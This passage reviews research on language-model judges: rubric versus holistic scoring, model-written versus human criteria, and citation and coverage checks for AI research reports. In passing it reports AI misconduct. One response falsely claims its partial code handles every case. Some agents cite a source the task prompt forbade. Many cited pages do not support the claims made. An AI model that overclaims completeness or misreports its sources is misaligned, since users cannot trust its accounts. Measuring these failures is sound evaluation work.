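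The study has only 45 pairs, from 15 tasks with three reports each, so the rise from 0.76 to 0.84 with guidance amounts to about three and a half pairs. A correlation over three reports is very unstable, even when averaged over 15 tasks, so differences of 0.01 to 0.03 between conditions are not evidence that one condition is better than another. The benefit of guidance is more credible because it appears in every column and because guidance brought the weaker judges closer to the stronger ones. The standard deviation of the five judges' correlations fell from 0.16 with the overall prompt to 0.06 with guidance.

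The judges' pairwise agreement of 0.84 is with the average of both experts' grades, so it isn't directly comparable with the 0.79 between the two experts.

Splitting also made the judges agree less with each other. Alpha fell from 0.46 to 0.32 when they graded five dimensions, but their rankings of the reports stayed about as similar as before. *Kendall's W*, which measures how similarly several judges rank the same texts on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.66 with both the overall prompt and the five dimensions. Differences in how generously judges grade affect alpha but not W, so the dimensions probably made some judges more lenient relative to others. With 101 criteria W fell to 0.58, so the longer list seems to have made the rankings less similar as well. Guidance raised W to 0.74.

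In a further test that complicates these results, Han and colleagues removed the 101 criteria from the full method but kept the guidance, and the correlation fell from 0.73 to 0.63. They also removed the guidance and kept the criteria, but the figures were the same as those in the third row of the table above, so this adds no new evidence. The table below combines the results.

| Correlation with experts | No guidance | Guidance |
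|---|---|---|
| Without the 101 criteria | 0.63 (overall), 0.66 (dimensions) | 0.63 |
| With the 101 criteria | 0.64 | 0.73 |

Neither the criteria nor the guidance raised the correlation much alone, but together they added about 0.1. Plausibly, each is less useful without the other. One of the criteria is whether the report includes every required element, and a judge without guidance has to guess what those elements are. A judge with guidance but no criteria knows what the report should contain, but has to decide how much this matters compared with reasoning or structure. Still, it is odd that a list of what an expert would look for didn't help at all on its own, and with 45 pairs the result could be due to chance.

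This is DEER's best evidence for splitting, but it leaves out the most interesting alternative, an overall judgement with guidance on a scale fine enough to avoid ties. Han and colleagues don't specify whether the judge with guidance alone gave one overall grade or graded each dimension. Testing the alternative on the same reports would take little work.

The choice of judge mattered more than any of this. With the full method, the correlation with the experts was 0.81 for GPT-5.2 and 0.63 for Claude Opus 4.1. Replacing the 10-point scoring scale with a 5-point one lowered the average correlation from 0.73 to 0.69, a larger change than splitting alone produced.

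### Checklists for short answers

In *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write yes-or-no checklists in six ways and tried each with eight judges. The judges chose the better of two responses in 885 pairs and, in a separate test, graded 250 responses from 1 to 5. After going through the checklist, the judge apparently gave a verdict on the whole response instead of counting the yeses, so the checklist would have guided the overall judgement without replacing it.

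They also tried using a checklist only for cases where the judge's verdicts had varied too much across ten evaluations without one. This made a statistically significant difference in 20 of the 48 combinations of judge and checklist type for pairs, but in none of them for grades.

The contrast is partly due to statistical power. The grading test had fewer cases, and its human graders agreed poorly, with correlations of 0.35 on the easy tasks and 0.52 on the hard ones, so a modest benefit would be difficult to detect. In the pairwise comparisons, where the human annotators agreed more than 90% of the time, having no checklist was the worst option for six of the eight judges. But no single way of writing checklists was best for every judge, and small models gained only slightly.

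Furuhashi and colleagues then removed individual items to see which ones helped a small judge model match people's verdicts. In checklists that had lowered agreement, about 40% of the items were harmful, though each generally had a small effect. Most of these items looked sensible, and 77% of those matched criteria that people had written for the same tasks. The researchers conclude that human grading is inconsistent and needs clearer criteria. A defender of holistic scoring could reply that the graders considered these points and reasonably gave them little weight.

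Most of this evidence comes from short tasks, such as computing a derivative or suggesting ways to be productive at home. A judge can consider all of a short answer at once, so it needs a list of criteria less than it would for a 20-page report.

### Rubrics and reference texts for longer writing

*RAVEL* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence for rubrics. It tests models on professional kinds of writing, including fiction, essays, reports and contracts. The tasks are to fill a gap in a text, expand an outline, revise a draft, or write a complete text, typically of one to two thousand words. For each task, 36 annotators with writing backgrounds graded model-written responses to 50 instructions. The researchers then checked how often the judge and the annotators preferred the same response. The judge normally receives a rubric, a set of traits to consider and a reference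 text, and the table shows the effect of removing one of them.

| What the judge received | Fill a gap | Expand an outline | Revise a draft | Write a complete text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 88% | 88% | 90% | 92% |
| No rubric | 76% | 78% | 74% | 72% |
| No traits | 78% | 82% | 78% | 76% |
| No reference text | 72% | 64% | 64% | 56% |

Removing the rubric lowered agreement by 10 to 20 points on each of the four tasks, and the average fell from 89.5% to 75%. The figures for individual tasks are all multiples of 2, which suggests one pair of responses for each of a task's 50 instructions. If so, a 10-point drop on one task means only five pairs, but the average drop across all 200 pairs is well beyond chance.

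Having a good reference text to compare with helped this judge even more than having a rubric that described what a good text is like. Without the reference, agreement on complete texts was 56%, barely better than chance, although the judge still had the rubric and the traits. With the reference but no rubric, agreement was 72%.

These results can be reconciled with DEER's, because in both studies a list of criteria helped little on its own and much more when combined with something specific to the task, either expert guidance or a reference text. DeepResearch Bench fits this pattern, since RACE's large advantage over a plain prompt also came from using criteria and a reference report together.

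Reference texts are harder to get outside a benchmark. Feng and colleagues started with existing professional writing and derived instructions that it would satisfy, so every task had a reference. Someone who asks an agent for a new report doesn't already have a good version to use as a reference.

### Learning how to combine the verdicts

If criteria contain useful information that a plain average loses, a better way of combining them might recover it. In an early attempt in 2024, Hashemi and colleagues trained a neural network to combine answers to nine questions. It predicted people's overall satisfaction with a conversation, on a scale from 1 to 4, with a root-mean-square error below 0.5, about half that of the uncalibrated baseline. But a method can achieve a low error by learning how generously people score, even if it can't tell good conversations from bad ones.

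Hong and colleagues' method, Rulers, has three stages. First, a language model turns a human rubric into a checklist that stays fixed for every text. Second, the judge marks each item as absent (0), partly present (1) or clearly present (2) and cites evidence from the text. A program converts these marks into scores for a few traits, such as organisation. Finally, a regression trained on 200 human-graded texts turns the trait scores into one grade, and a further adjustment makes the spread of grades match that of the human grades.

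The regression includes squares and products of its inputs. With only two trait scores, s₁ and s₂, it would have the form

grade = b₀ + b₁s₁ + b₂s₂ + b₃s₁² + b₄s₁s₂ + b₅s₂².

The term b₄s₁s₂ lets the value of good structure depend on the quality of the evidence. A formula with this term can therefore rank the balanced report above both lopsided ones, which no weighted average can do. Part of the argument for holistic scoring is an objection to simply adding up scores, and a designer can accept that objection and still score each criterion separately.

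The table compares Rulers with a single overall score and with CheckEval, an existing checklist method, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The measure is *quadratic weighted kappa*, a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises each disagreement by the square of its size. "Calibrated" means the researchers also adjusted the method's final score using 200 human-graded texts.

| Dataset | Overall score | Checklist | Overall score, calibrated | Checklist, calibrated | Rulers |
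|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0 (essays) | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| DREsS (essays by learners of English) | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| SummHF (summaries) | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| WebNLG (short texts from data) | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.61 |

After calibration, the checklist and the single overall score are practically equal, differing by no more than 0.024. Much of their apparent difference on DREsS came from how they used the scale. Without calibration, the checklist beat the overall score in only nine of 16 combinations of dataset and judge. A third method, scoring a few traits separately, beat the overall score in 11 of the 16, including seven of the eight with essays. Splitting quality into a handful of parts may therefore help with essays even when a long checklist doesn't.

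Rulers is far ahead on both sets of essays but only slightly ahead on the other two datasets. With Llama models as judges, it wasn't the best method for summaries. Hong and colleagues argue that calibration alone can't explain its lead, since the other methods still trailed after the same calibration. But those methods gave the regression only a final score, whereas Rulers gave it several trait scores and other signals that it could learn to combine. This learned combination could be the main reason for the lead.

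None of the tests removes the regression. Dropping the fixed checklist, the evidence and the final adjustment one at a time lowered kappa on ASAP 2.0 from 0.71 to between 0.66 and 0.68. These drops are within the margin of error, and the resulting kappas are still far above that of any calibrated rival. Running the same regression on trait scores from an ordinary prompt would show how much the rest of the method contributes.

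Collecting the human grades takes the most work. At an hour and a half per report, as in DEER, grading 200 reports once would take 300 hours. Using 100 texts instead of 200 made almost no difference on ASAP 2.0, but lowered kappa on DREsS from 0.53 to 0.50.

Jahan and colleagues use a still simpler formula. They collected 1.3 million human choices between pairs of long answers from existing datasets, then took a sample of about 5,000 and scored each answer on nine features. Language models scored some of these, including coherence and completeness, and conventional software scored others, such as grammar. A logistic regression then predicted which answer people preferred from the weighted differences between the two sets of scores:

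P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = w₁(a₁ − b₁) + … + w₉(a₉ − b₉).

Coherence had the largest weight, 0.59. If two answers differ only by one point on coherence, the formula gives the more coherent one a 64% chance of winning. Completeness came next with 0.41, while factuality had only 0.05.

The formula picked the preferred answer 68.3% of the time, compared with 69.4% for GPT-4o with a plain prompt. Giving GPT-4o the definitions of the nine features raised its accuracy to 69.8%, or about five more pairs in a test set of roughly 1,400. So the features can nearly replace an overall judgement, but adding them to the prompt barely improves it. The two features with the most weight in the formula, coherence and completeness, are themselves a language model's judgements of the whole answer.

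Scoring each answer separately has one clear advantage over choosing between pairs, because scores can't produce a cycle where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. In tests for such cycles, GPT-4o's pairwise choices formed one 4.7% of the time, and Gemini-2.5-flash's did 15.3% of the time. A single overall grade for each text would also prevent these cycles.

### Agreement with people and diagnosis of faults

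Researchers often defend rubrics by claiming both that they bring scores closer to people's and that they reveal what is wrong with a text, but each claim needs its own evidence. A developer who wants to know which of two agents writes better reports needs only scores close to people's, and the evidence above suggests that a well-calibrated overall grade might provide most of that closeness. To improve an agent, the developer needs to know which faults to fix, even if those faults hardly affected readers' grades.

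DEER's results for Claude Opus 4.5 show why a breakdown is useful. With web search, the model's score for information integrity rose from 2.27 to 6.92 out of 10, and its average over all seven dimensions rose from 5.67 to 6.41. But its score for fulfilling the request fell from 5.08 to 4.57, and analysis and structure also fell by more than half a point each. Han and colleagues suggest that outside material can blur the line of argument. An overall grade would have shown at most the net change, so a developer might not have looked for the losses. For GPT-5.2, the same three scores hardly changed, so the problem may be specific to certain models.

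A formula can predict people's choices well and still be a poor guide to writing. In the formula that Jahan and colleagues fitted, relevance has a weight of −0.31, so it favours the less relevant of two otherwise equal answers. They suspect that wordy answers scored well on relevance but readers preferred other answers. Relevance may also overlap with coherence and completeness, in which case its weight would partly correct for theirs. Neither explanation implies that writers should make their answers less relevant.

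Rulers requires the judge to cite evidence, which is also easier to justify as an aid to diagnosis than as a way to improve agreement with human grades. On the essays, dropping the requirement changed agreement by no more than the margin of error. But a writer who doubts a verdict can check whether the cited passage supports it, which isn't possible with a score alone.

DEER's breakdown is plausible but largely untested, because the experts gave each report only one overall grade. The study can't show whether the judge's score for reasoning matches an expert's view of the reasoning, or whether any of the 101 criteria identifies the fault it describes. A judge could form a general impression, give every criterion a score near it, and still agree well with the experts overall. Comparisons between dimensions are particularly uncertain. OpenAI's agent scored 7.5 for format and 4.8 for fulfilling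 the request, but the judge may be more lenient about format. Comparing two agents on the same dimension avoids this problem.

One way to test a diagnosis is to introduce a fault into a report and check whether only the matching score falls. The deletions in RubricAtlas did this for missing content, and a similar test for reasoning could reverse an inference or remove a step. Another way is to ask experts to grade each dimension as well as the whole report. DEER's experts had already spent an hour and a half on each report, so five more grades would have taken little extra time.

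## Whether models choose the criteria that people would choose

A list of criteria can bring a judge's grades closer to people's only if it describes what people care about. DEER compares grading with a list to grading without one, so it doesn't show whether a different author would have written a better list. Testing this requires keeping the judge and the texts the same and changing only the source of the criteria. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, March 2026) did this with 1,147 pairs of responses to users' requests.

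### One judge with and without a human list

The pairs came from existing collections in which people had marked the better response. Zhang and colleagues kept only pairs that were difficult for at least one of three reasons. Some requests combined several requirements, including unstated ones. In some pairs, the worse response was at least 1.5 times as long as the better one, looked more polished or sounded more confident. In others, the errors were in the reasoning, so the final answers alone didn't show which response was better. About 37% of the pairs are general chat, and coding and science make up about 24% each.

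For each request, two annotators independently wrote yes-or-no criteria without seeing either response, so they couldn't tailor the criteria to the preferred one. A senior reviewer then merged their drafts and kept only the criteria they agreed on, usually four to six.

Seven judges then picked the better response with no list, with a list they had written themselves from the request, and with the human list. Guessing would score 50%.

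| Judge | No list | Its own list | Human list |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

The five judges that did better than guessing without a list of criteria gained only 2 to 4 points from writing their own. Replacing a judge's own list with the human one added 22 to 28 points. The smallest of these gains, for Gemini-3-Pro, amounts to about 250 more pairs judged correctly. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Support Vector Rubrics*, repeated the experiment with GPT-OSS-120B and got similar figures of 55.2% without a list, 59.0% with the model's own list and 83.1% with the human one.

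People also did badly when they used a model's criteria. Two annotators judged 100 of the pairs and were right 92% of the time with the human lists, but only 61% of the time with lists written by Gemini. Gemini scored 83% and 54% on the same pairs. So most of the problem is in the lists, and a better judge would not fix it.

### How a plausible list reverses a verdict

One user asked for Java code to convert SQL queries into MongoDB queries and wanted it "to handle all the cases". No code can realistically do that, so the human list requires a response to say so, define which queries its code supports, and provide working code for those.

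Under the model's list, a good response must handle "all the cases" and use a particular software library and programming pattern, neither of which the user mentioned. One response offers a partial converter and claims that it handles everything. The other explains that full conversion isn't feasible and proposes a converter for a limited set of queries. This honest response ranks higher under the human list but lower under the model's, where it counts as incomplete.

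Another user asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year" without giving an interest rate. The human list rewards asking for the rate, while the model's list rewards correct arithmetic and therefore favours a response that assumed 3%. This case is more debatable, since some users would rather get an estimate with a stated assumption than a question.

If models mainly miss what users leave unsaid, the gap should be smallest where users spell out what they want. The results for Gemini-3-Flash with a prompting method called OpenRubric are consistent with this prediction.

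| Type of request | Model's list | Human list | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following detailed instructions | 74.2% | 85.5% | 11.3 |
| Science | 65.2% | 84.4% | 19.2 |
| General chat | 54.4% | 82.1% | 27.7 |
| Coding | 59.0% | 88.2% | 29.2 |
| Safety | 25.3% | 91.3% | 66.0 |

With DeepSeek as the judge, the gap was also smallest for detailed instructions, at 8 points, and largest for safety, at 64. On safety, the human lists often require a refusal, whereas the model's lists tend to reward doing what the user asked. When to refuse is a policy decision that a model can't infer from the request. But safety makes up only 7% of the pairs, and without it Gemini-3-Flash's overall gap would still be about 24 points.

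### How much of the human list a model reproduces

Zhang and colleagues also compared the lists directly. *Rubric recall* is the share of the human criteria that match at least one of the model's. The *hallucination rate*, as they call it, is the share of the model's criteria that match none of the human ones. If a person writes five criteria, a model writes ten, and two on each list match, recall is 40% and the hallucination rate is 80%. Across five methods of generating criteria, recall ranged from 26% to 54% and the hallucination rate from 54% to 76%.

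"Hallucination" is a misleading name, because a reasonable criterion counts as hallucinated if the annotators left it out. A broader version of a criterion they included also counts, since two criteria match only if they would accept and reject essentially the same responses. Another language model rated how necessary each criterion was to the request. It put 17.9% of the model-written criteria and 10.1% of the human-written ones in the lowest category, which is for irrelevant or invented requirements. Most of the unmatched criteria are therefore probably reasonable.

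We also don't know what recall a second person would achieve. Two annotators independently drafted each list, so Zhang and colleagues could have measured how much of one draft appears in the other, but they don't report this. If people matched only 60% of each other's criteria, the best method's recall of 54% would be close to human performance.

Sampling more criteria from the model didn't improve accuracy. As the number rose from 4 to 32, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8%, and Gemini-3-Flash's stayed near 57%. Having the model revise its list made little difference. More human criteria did help, raising Gemini-3-Flash's accuracy from 75.4% with two chosen at random to 85.3% with up to eight.

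Two random human criteria worked surprisingly well compared with OpenRubric's criteria. OpenRubric writes about 15 criteria per request and recovers nearly half of the human list, or two or three of a typical five, yet Gemini-3-Flash scored only 58% with them. Perhaps the 11 or so unmatched criteria outweigh the useful ones, or perhaps OpenRubric recovers mainly the obvious criteria, which both responses meet. Giving a judge only the matched criteria would help show which explanation is right.

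### Pairs chosen to mislead the judge

Without a list of criteria, DeepSeek-v3.2 did much worse than chance, largely because Zhang and colleagues had looked for pairs in which the worse response seems better. A list that ignores length and polish corrects this mistake, so human criteria probably help more on these pairs than on ordinary ones.

On three more general preference benchmarks, Sun and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-120B averaged 87.0% with no list of criteria and 78.5% with a list it wrote itself. Better criteria could add at most 21.5 points to the second figure, whereas human criteria added 28 points on RubricBench. The researchers had no human lists for these three benchmarks, so the gap between human and model criteria there is unknown.

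These results also show that a judge can do worse with criteria it wrote itself than with none. Yue, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rubrics*, found the same with a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, whose accuracy on one benchmark fell from 57.0% to 50.6% when it wrote criteria first. The accuracy of a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, hardly changed on that benchmark and fell by less than two percentage points on another.

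Few of RubricBench's tasks resemble a research report. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that yes-or-no criteria may not capture degrees of quality in subjective work such as creative writing. Evidence from longer professional tasks is more mixed.

*FinAutoRubric* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compared model-written criteria with experts' criteria on three benchmarks of financial research. Five simple methods for writing criteria covered 47% to 95% of the experts' criteria when only the requirement had to match, but 13% to 46% when the expected answer also had to match. For example, both lists might include a company's debt ratio, but only the expert's would give the correct figure. One method covered more of the experts' requirements than the paper's own method did, but its ranking of the answers was the least similar to the experts' on all three benchmarks.

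In their own method, one model researches every expected value and a model from another company checks it. Both follow guidance that experts wrote once for all tasks. This raised coverage with matching answers to between 41% and 81%. Three analysts then compared the resulting lists with the experts' lists for 45 questions, without knowing which was which, and each significantly preferred the model-written ones. The analysts work in-house at the company behind the method, so they may share the preferences built into its guidance, but the experiment still shows that lists written by people aren't always better.

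Without such guidance, the gap was still large in October 2026. In *Rubricon*, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) ranked eight recent models' answers to each question, once with an expert's list of criteria and once with a model's. To produce the model's list, their method drafts several, keeps the one that best separates a strong model's answers from a weak model's, and then adds and removes criteria. The method outperformed five alternatives, but the average Spearman correlation between its rankings and those from the experts' lists was only 0.39 to 0.52 on four benchmarks. Very roughly, the two lists put 65% of pairs of answers in the same order.

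Some of that disagreement comes from the judge's inconsistency, and strong models' answers may be too close in quality to rank reliably. Tkachenko and colleagues didn't test a second expert's list, which might not agree perfectly with the first either. On RubricBench their method scored 59.8%, counting only pairs with clearly different scores. They recommend that experts always review the lists.

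### Agreement on broad headings

Models seem to choose criteria much more as people do when the criteria are general. *Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026) used GER-Eval, in which five models wrote criteria for chat answers, dialogue, news summaries and biomedical summaries. Each list applied to a whole dataset and contained five to eight qualities, such as coherence or relevance. Depending on the model and prompt, 59% to 94% of the criteria matched one that the dataset's human graders had used. The figure for RubricBench is 24% to 46%, probably because "coherence" is much easier to match than a requirement to admit that a task is impossible.

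Siro and colleagues had each model score the same texts with and without examples of graded texts. Averaged over the five models and four datasets, the two sets of scores agreed 69% of the time when the model used its own criteria and 71% when it used human criteria. These consistency results don't support their conclusion that models interpret their own criteria more effectively than human ones.

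Agreement between models depended heavily on the subject. When several models applied Llama's criteria to dialogue, the intraclass correlation ranged from 0.73 to 0.81. For GPT-4o's criteria on dialogue, it ranged from 0.40 for creativity to 0.78 for depth. On biomedical summaries, it was below 0.2 for every criterion from either model, and often near zero.

Agreement with people showed the same contrast. When the models used the human graders' criteria, their scores correlated with human scores at about 0.8 for dialogue, but at no more than 0.30 for biomedical summaries. People had chosen the criteria, so bad criteria can't explain the low correlation. The models, none of them recent, may have known too little about the subject to apply the criteria. So even criteria written by people may not be enough for grading a specialised report if the model can't tell whether the report meets them.

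### Borrowing criteria from similar questions

Models might choose criteria closer to people's if they are shown examples. *RubricRAG* (Dhole, 2026) tested this on HealthBench, a collection of health questions with criteria written by physicians. For each new question, a search program finds the 20 most similar questions and puts their criteria in the prompt. On 300 questions, the model missed 41% of the physicians' criteria, down from 56% without the examples, and 42% of its own criteria matched none of the physicians', also down from 56%. Its lists became somewhat more repetitive.

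In one example, a woman in labour at a small rural health post asks what to do if there are complications. The unaided model's list covers urgent transfer and warning signs but is generic. The physicians' list includes raising the hips if the umbilical cord comes out first, and penalises advice to perform manoeuvres that a woman in labour can't do on herself. With borrowed criteria, the model added preparing for transport and took more account of the post's limited resources, but still left out the advice about the cord.

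The unaided list also mistakenly gives negative points to five kinds of good behaviour, such as not downplaying the urgency. The positive points add up to 17 and the negative points to −17. If a judge applies the list literally, a perfect answer scores 0, while an answer that meets the positive criteria but commits all five faults scores the full 17. The list written with borrowed criteria contains this error only once.

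This error may explain some of the improvement. Physician-written answers averaged −0.04 under the unaided model's lists and 0.37 under the physicians' lists. Giving the model example criteria from randomly chosen questions raised the average to 0.40, so the examples may have helped largely by showing the model how to use negative points.

Examples from similar questions helped slightly more than random examples. The Spearman correlation between scores from the model's lists and from the physicians' lists was 0.43 for the unaided model, 0.47 with random examples and 0.50 with similar ones. It reached 0.55 when the model also skipped its usual reasoning before writing. The similarity of the questions accounts for only about 0.03 of the 0.12 gain. These correlations use a single answer per question, so they don't show whether the same answer would score best on both lists.

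Dhole also tried the method on ResearchRubrics, where the similarity between the model's criteria and the experts' rose from 0.51 to 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1, as scored by a small judge model. No one has tested whether this makes the grades of reports more accurate.

### Missing requirements, needless strictness and wrong priorities

Yue and colleagues had a language model classify the errors a judge made when using its own criteria. Missing criteria were the most common problem, at 34.2%, and misaligned or overly rigid criteria accounted for 24.1%. The researchers attribute these problems mainly to the model writing its list before seeing the responses. But RubricBench's annotators hadn't seen the responses either, and their lists worked well. People seem to be better than models at anticipating how a response to a request could go wrong.

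Needless strictness seems to be a smaller problem. In RubricBench, 13.7% of the model-written criteria were both strict and unnecessary, compared with 8.4% of the human ones. But a single such criterion can reverse a verdict, as requiring a particular library might in the SQL case. Extra conditions also seem to have done harm when a model expanded the experts' criteria in ResearchRubrics.

The best evidence on priorities comes from Sun and colleagues' attempt to close the gap. They showed a model pairs of responses, told it which response in each pair people preferred, and asked for criteria that would distinguish the two, which produced about 1,000 criteria. They then trained a small network on about 35,000 human preferences to choose and weight criteria for each request. Using the six highest-ranked criteria with their weights, GPT-OSS-120B scored 82.8% on RubricBench, almost the same as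 with the human lists. When the same six criteria were weighted equally, its accuracy fell to 64.3%.

A model can evidently write useful criteria once it has seen what people prefer. Human lists do well without weights, probably because choosing only four to six essential criteria already sets priorities. Weights made almost no difference in RACE, but the judge there had made them up without learning from anyone's preferences.

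The preferences came from HelpSteer3, which also supplied some of RubricBench's pairs. Sun and colleagues removed examples with overlapping text, but the network could still have learned the tastes of HelpSteer3's annotators. On the more general benchmarks, the learned criteria scored 87.2%, about the same as grading without a list.

The learned criteria and the human lists also made different errors, although their scores were similar. On 307 of the 1,147 pairs, one was right and the other wrong, and each was wrong in about half of these cases. In one of them, a user wanted a polite email explaining that they had no partners yet. People preferred the short reply, but the human list rewarded completeness and so favoured a long one that covered topics the user hadn't asked for. Human criteria are therefore an imperfect standard for what people want, and a model's list can differ from them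 without being worse.

Judges also make errors in prioritizing criteria when the criteria themselves are right. Using lists written by people, judges in RubricBench still got about 15% of the pairs wrong. One judge identified that a response lacked the complete code the list required, but chose it anyway for its better explanation. In another case, both responses failed to name a real NFL quarterback, and the judge chose the one that met more of the remaining criteria. When both responses met the whole list, a judge added a criterion to break the tie. Zhang and colleagues suggest marking some criteria as mandatory or giving them explicit weights.

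A model can't infer some priorities from the task. *Rubric Spans are Label Representations* (2026) compares human and model-written scoring guides for students' short answers. In one dataset, the human guides focus on the number of scientific questions and the presence of variation, while the model's guides emphasise depth of understanding and specific biological concepts. Either approach could be sensible, but only the teachers know what the exercise was for. They could tell the model the purpose in a sentence or two, which would take much less time than writing the whole guide.

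## Checking coverage and verifiability, which the text alone does not show

Coverage and verifiability are especially hard to judge by reading, even with well-chosen criteria. The text doesn't show what was left out, so a judge without knowledge of the subject has no basis for detecting an omission. A citation looks the same whether or not the cited page supports the sentence.

*Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), a test of AI-written investment reports, describes an agent that gave the wrong date for the end of the UK competition regulator's investigation into Amazon's marketplace. The agent wrote that the investigation closed in February 2024 and cited the regulator's page on the case, which gives the date as 3 November. A judge would have to open that page to discover the mistake.

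*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) checked the citations in reports by 14 language models. Every link in GPT-5.4's reports worked, and 94% led to a page on the right subject, but the page supported the claim only 48% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest rate of supported claims, at 77%.

Checking claims can't reveal what a report leaves out, as Huang and colleagues point out, so coverage needs a separate test.

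### Two shares and a worked example

To check citations, a language model breaks the report into claims and pairs each with the source cited for it. A program fetches the pages, a model judges whether each page supports its claim, and the score is the share of claims that are supported. A coverage test instead starts from a list of facts that a good report should contain and checks whether each one appears in the report.

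Wiki Live Challenge does both, in addition to grading the writing on 39 criteria. Gemini-2.5-flash extracts the facts from the Wikipedia article. For each fact, a search finds the ten most relevant statements in the agent's article, and the model decides whether any of them confirms it. With n facts,

coverage = (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ) / n,

where f is 1 if the agent's article confirms the fact and 0 if it omits or contradicts it. For the m statements in the agent's article that have a citation,

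reference accuracy = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₘ) / m,

where s is 1 if the cited page supports the statement and 0 otherwise.

Suppose Wikipedia's article on a volcano contains five facts: its height, type of rock, the year of its last eruption, the number of people evacuated and the name of the observatory. An agent's article gets the height and rock right and the year wrong, and leaves out the other two facts. It also includes a correct figure of 40,000 tourists a year, which isn't in Wikipedia's article. The agent's article has a coverage of 2/5, or 40%.

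The cited pages support the statements about the height, the tourists and the year. The year is wrong, but it passes the citation check because the agent copied it from the unreliable site it cites. The statement about the rock is true but fails the check, because the page cited for it doesn't mention rock. Reference accuracy is therefore 3/4, or 75%. The fact about tourists counts towards that score but adds nothing to coverage.

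### Good writing with few of the facts

The table shows the results for all eleven systems. The conflict columns give the share of an agent's statements that contradict Wikipedia or the page cited for them. The last column gives the share that cite the Wikipedia article used for comparison, even though the task prompt forbade it.

| System | Writing score | Coverage | Reference accuracy | Conflict with Wikipedia | Conflict with cited page | Cites the Wikipedia article |
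|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-pro | 58.33 | 28.83% | 66.98% | 7.62% | 4.23% | 23.35% |
| LangChain with GPT-5 | 53.62 | 20.96% | 67.60% | 10.45% | 3.14% | 0.09% |
| Gemini-2.5-pro | 35.18 | 30.76% | 41.68% | 7.79% | 4.58% | 14.74% |
| OpenAI o3 | 31.08 | 25.12% | 57.44% | 9.12% | 3.95% | 0.83% |
| Grok | 28.38 | 20.73% | 60.63% | 11.40% | 4.96% | 0.00% |
| Perplexity | 27.38 | 29.21% | 28.27% | 7.74% | 3.04% | 33.77% |
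| Qwen-3-max | 25.15 | 22.22% | 61.44% | 10.41% | 6.87% | 4.67% |
| LangChain with GPT-4.1 | 20.67 | 7.08% | 7.34% | 24.69% | 2.94% | 1.13% |
| Doubao | 19.13 | 22.97% | 37.05% | 9.78% | 4.65% | 0.00% |
| Tongyi | 15.05 | 22.73% | – | 9.89% | – | – |
| Deep Researcher | 2.28 | 5.62% | – | 9.98% | – | – |

No agent covered even a third of Wikipedia's facts. LangChain with GPT-5 ranked second on writing but eighth on coverage. Tongyi ranked higher than it on coverage despite ranking tenth on writing. Across all eleven systems, the Spearman correlation between writing and coverage is only 0.49.

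Gemini-2.5-pro and LangChain with GPT-5 won the same share of verdicts on the writing criteria for breadth, but Gemini's articles contained nearly 1.5 times as many of the facts. The judge had the Wikipedia article both times, so even with a reference, a judge may fail to detect how much an article omits.

In an article on a parasitic ant, all the agents gave the general definitions, but none found precise figures such as gene counts. They did well on the methods section and badly on evolutionary relationships and defence. The coverage formula gives a gene count the same weight as the definition of the species, so an article with 30% coverage could include most of what an ordinary reader needs.

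There is also no human baseline. As with *DeepResearch Bench II*, measuring how far 30.76% falls below a person's score would require a second human-written text on the same subject.

The conflict rates also need careful interpretation. LangChain with GPT-4.1 contradicted its cited pages least often but contradicted Wikipedia most often. The cited pages supported only 7% of its statements and neither supported nor contradicted about 90%, so there is little evidence for Wang and colleagues' suggestion that it may have faithfully repeated its sources' errors.

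### Which sentences a citation covers

FACT, the citation check in DeepResearch Bench, also uses Gemini-2.5-flash. It pairs statements with web addresses, then merges statements that repeat the same fact from the same page. It reports two numbers. *Citation accuracy* is the share of pairs in which the page supports the statement, calculated for each report and then averaged. *Effective citations* is the average number of supported pairs per report. If the pages support 9 of 10 pairs in one report and 60 of 100 in another, citation accuracy is (90% + 60%) / 2 = 75%, and effective citations is (9 + 60) / 2 = 34.5.

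Gemini's agent had the highest number of effective citations per report, 111, with an accuracy of 81%. Perplexity's had 31, with an accuracy of 90%. These figures imply roughly 25 unsupported citations in a typical Gemini report and three or four in a Perplexity report. The effective citation count does not penalize unsupported citations, so it is best read together with accuracy.

RACE can't detect differences in citation accuracy, because it grades reports without their citations. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Perplexity's Sonar Reasoning Pro, both with web search, had similar RACE scores (40.67 and 40.22), but their citation accuracy was 94% and 39%, respectively.

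Du and colleagues compared the checking model with people on 100 pairs. It agreed with 96% of the human "support" verdicts and 92% of the "not support" verdicts. At those error rates, a measured accuracy of 81% would correspond to a true accuracy of about 83%, so the checker's mistakes matter little here. The rule for pairing statements with citations probably matters much more. Wiki Live Challenge uses the same checking model and page-fetching tool, but its results for similar products look very different.

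| Agent | FACT, spring 2025 | Wiki Live Challenge, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 90.24% | 28.27% |
| Grok | 83.59% | 60.63% |
| Gemini-2.5-pro | 81.44% | 41.68% |
| OpenAI | 77.96% | 57.44% |

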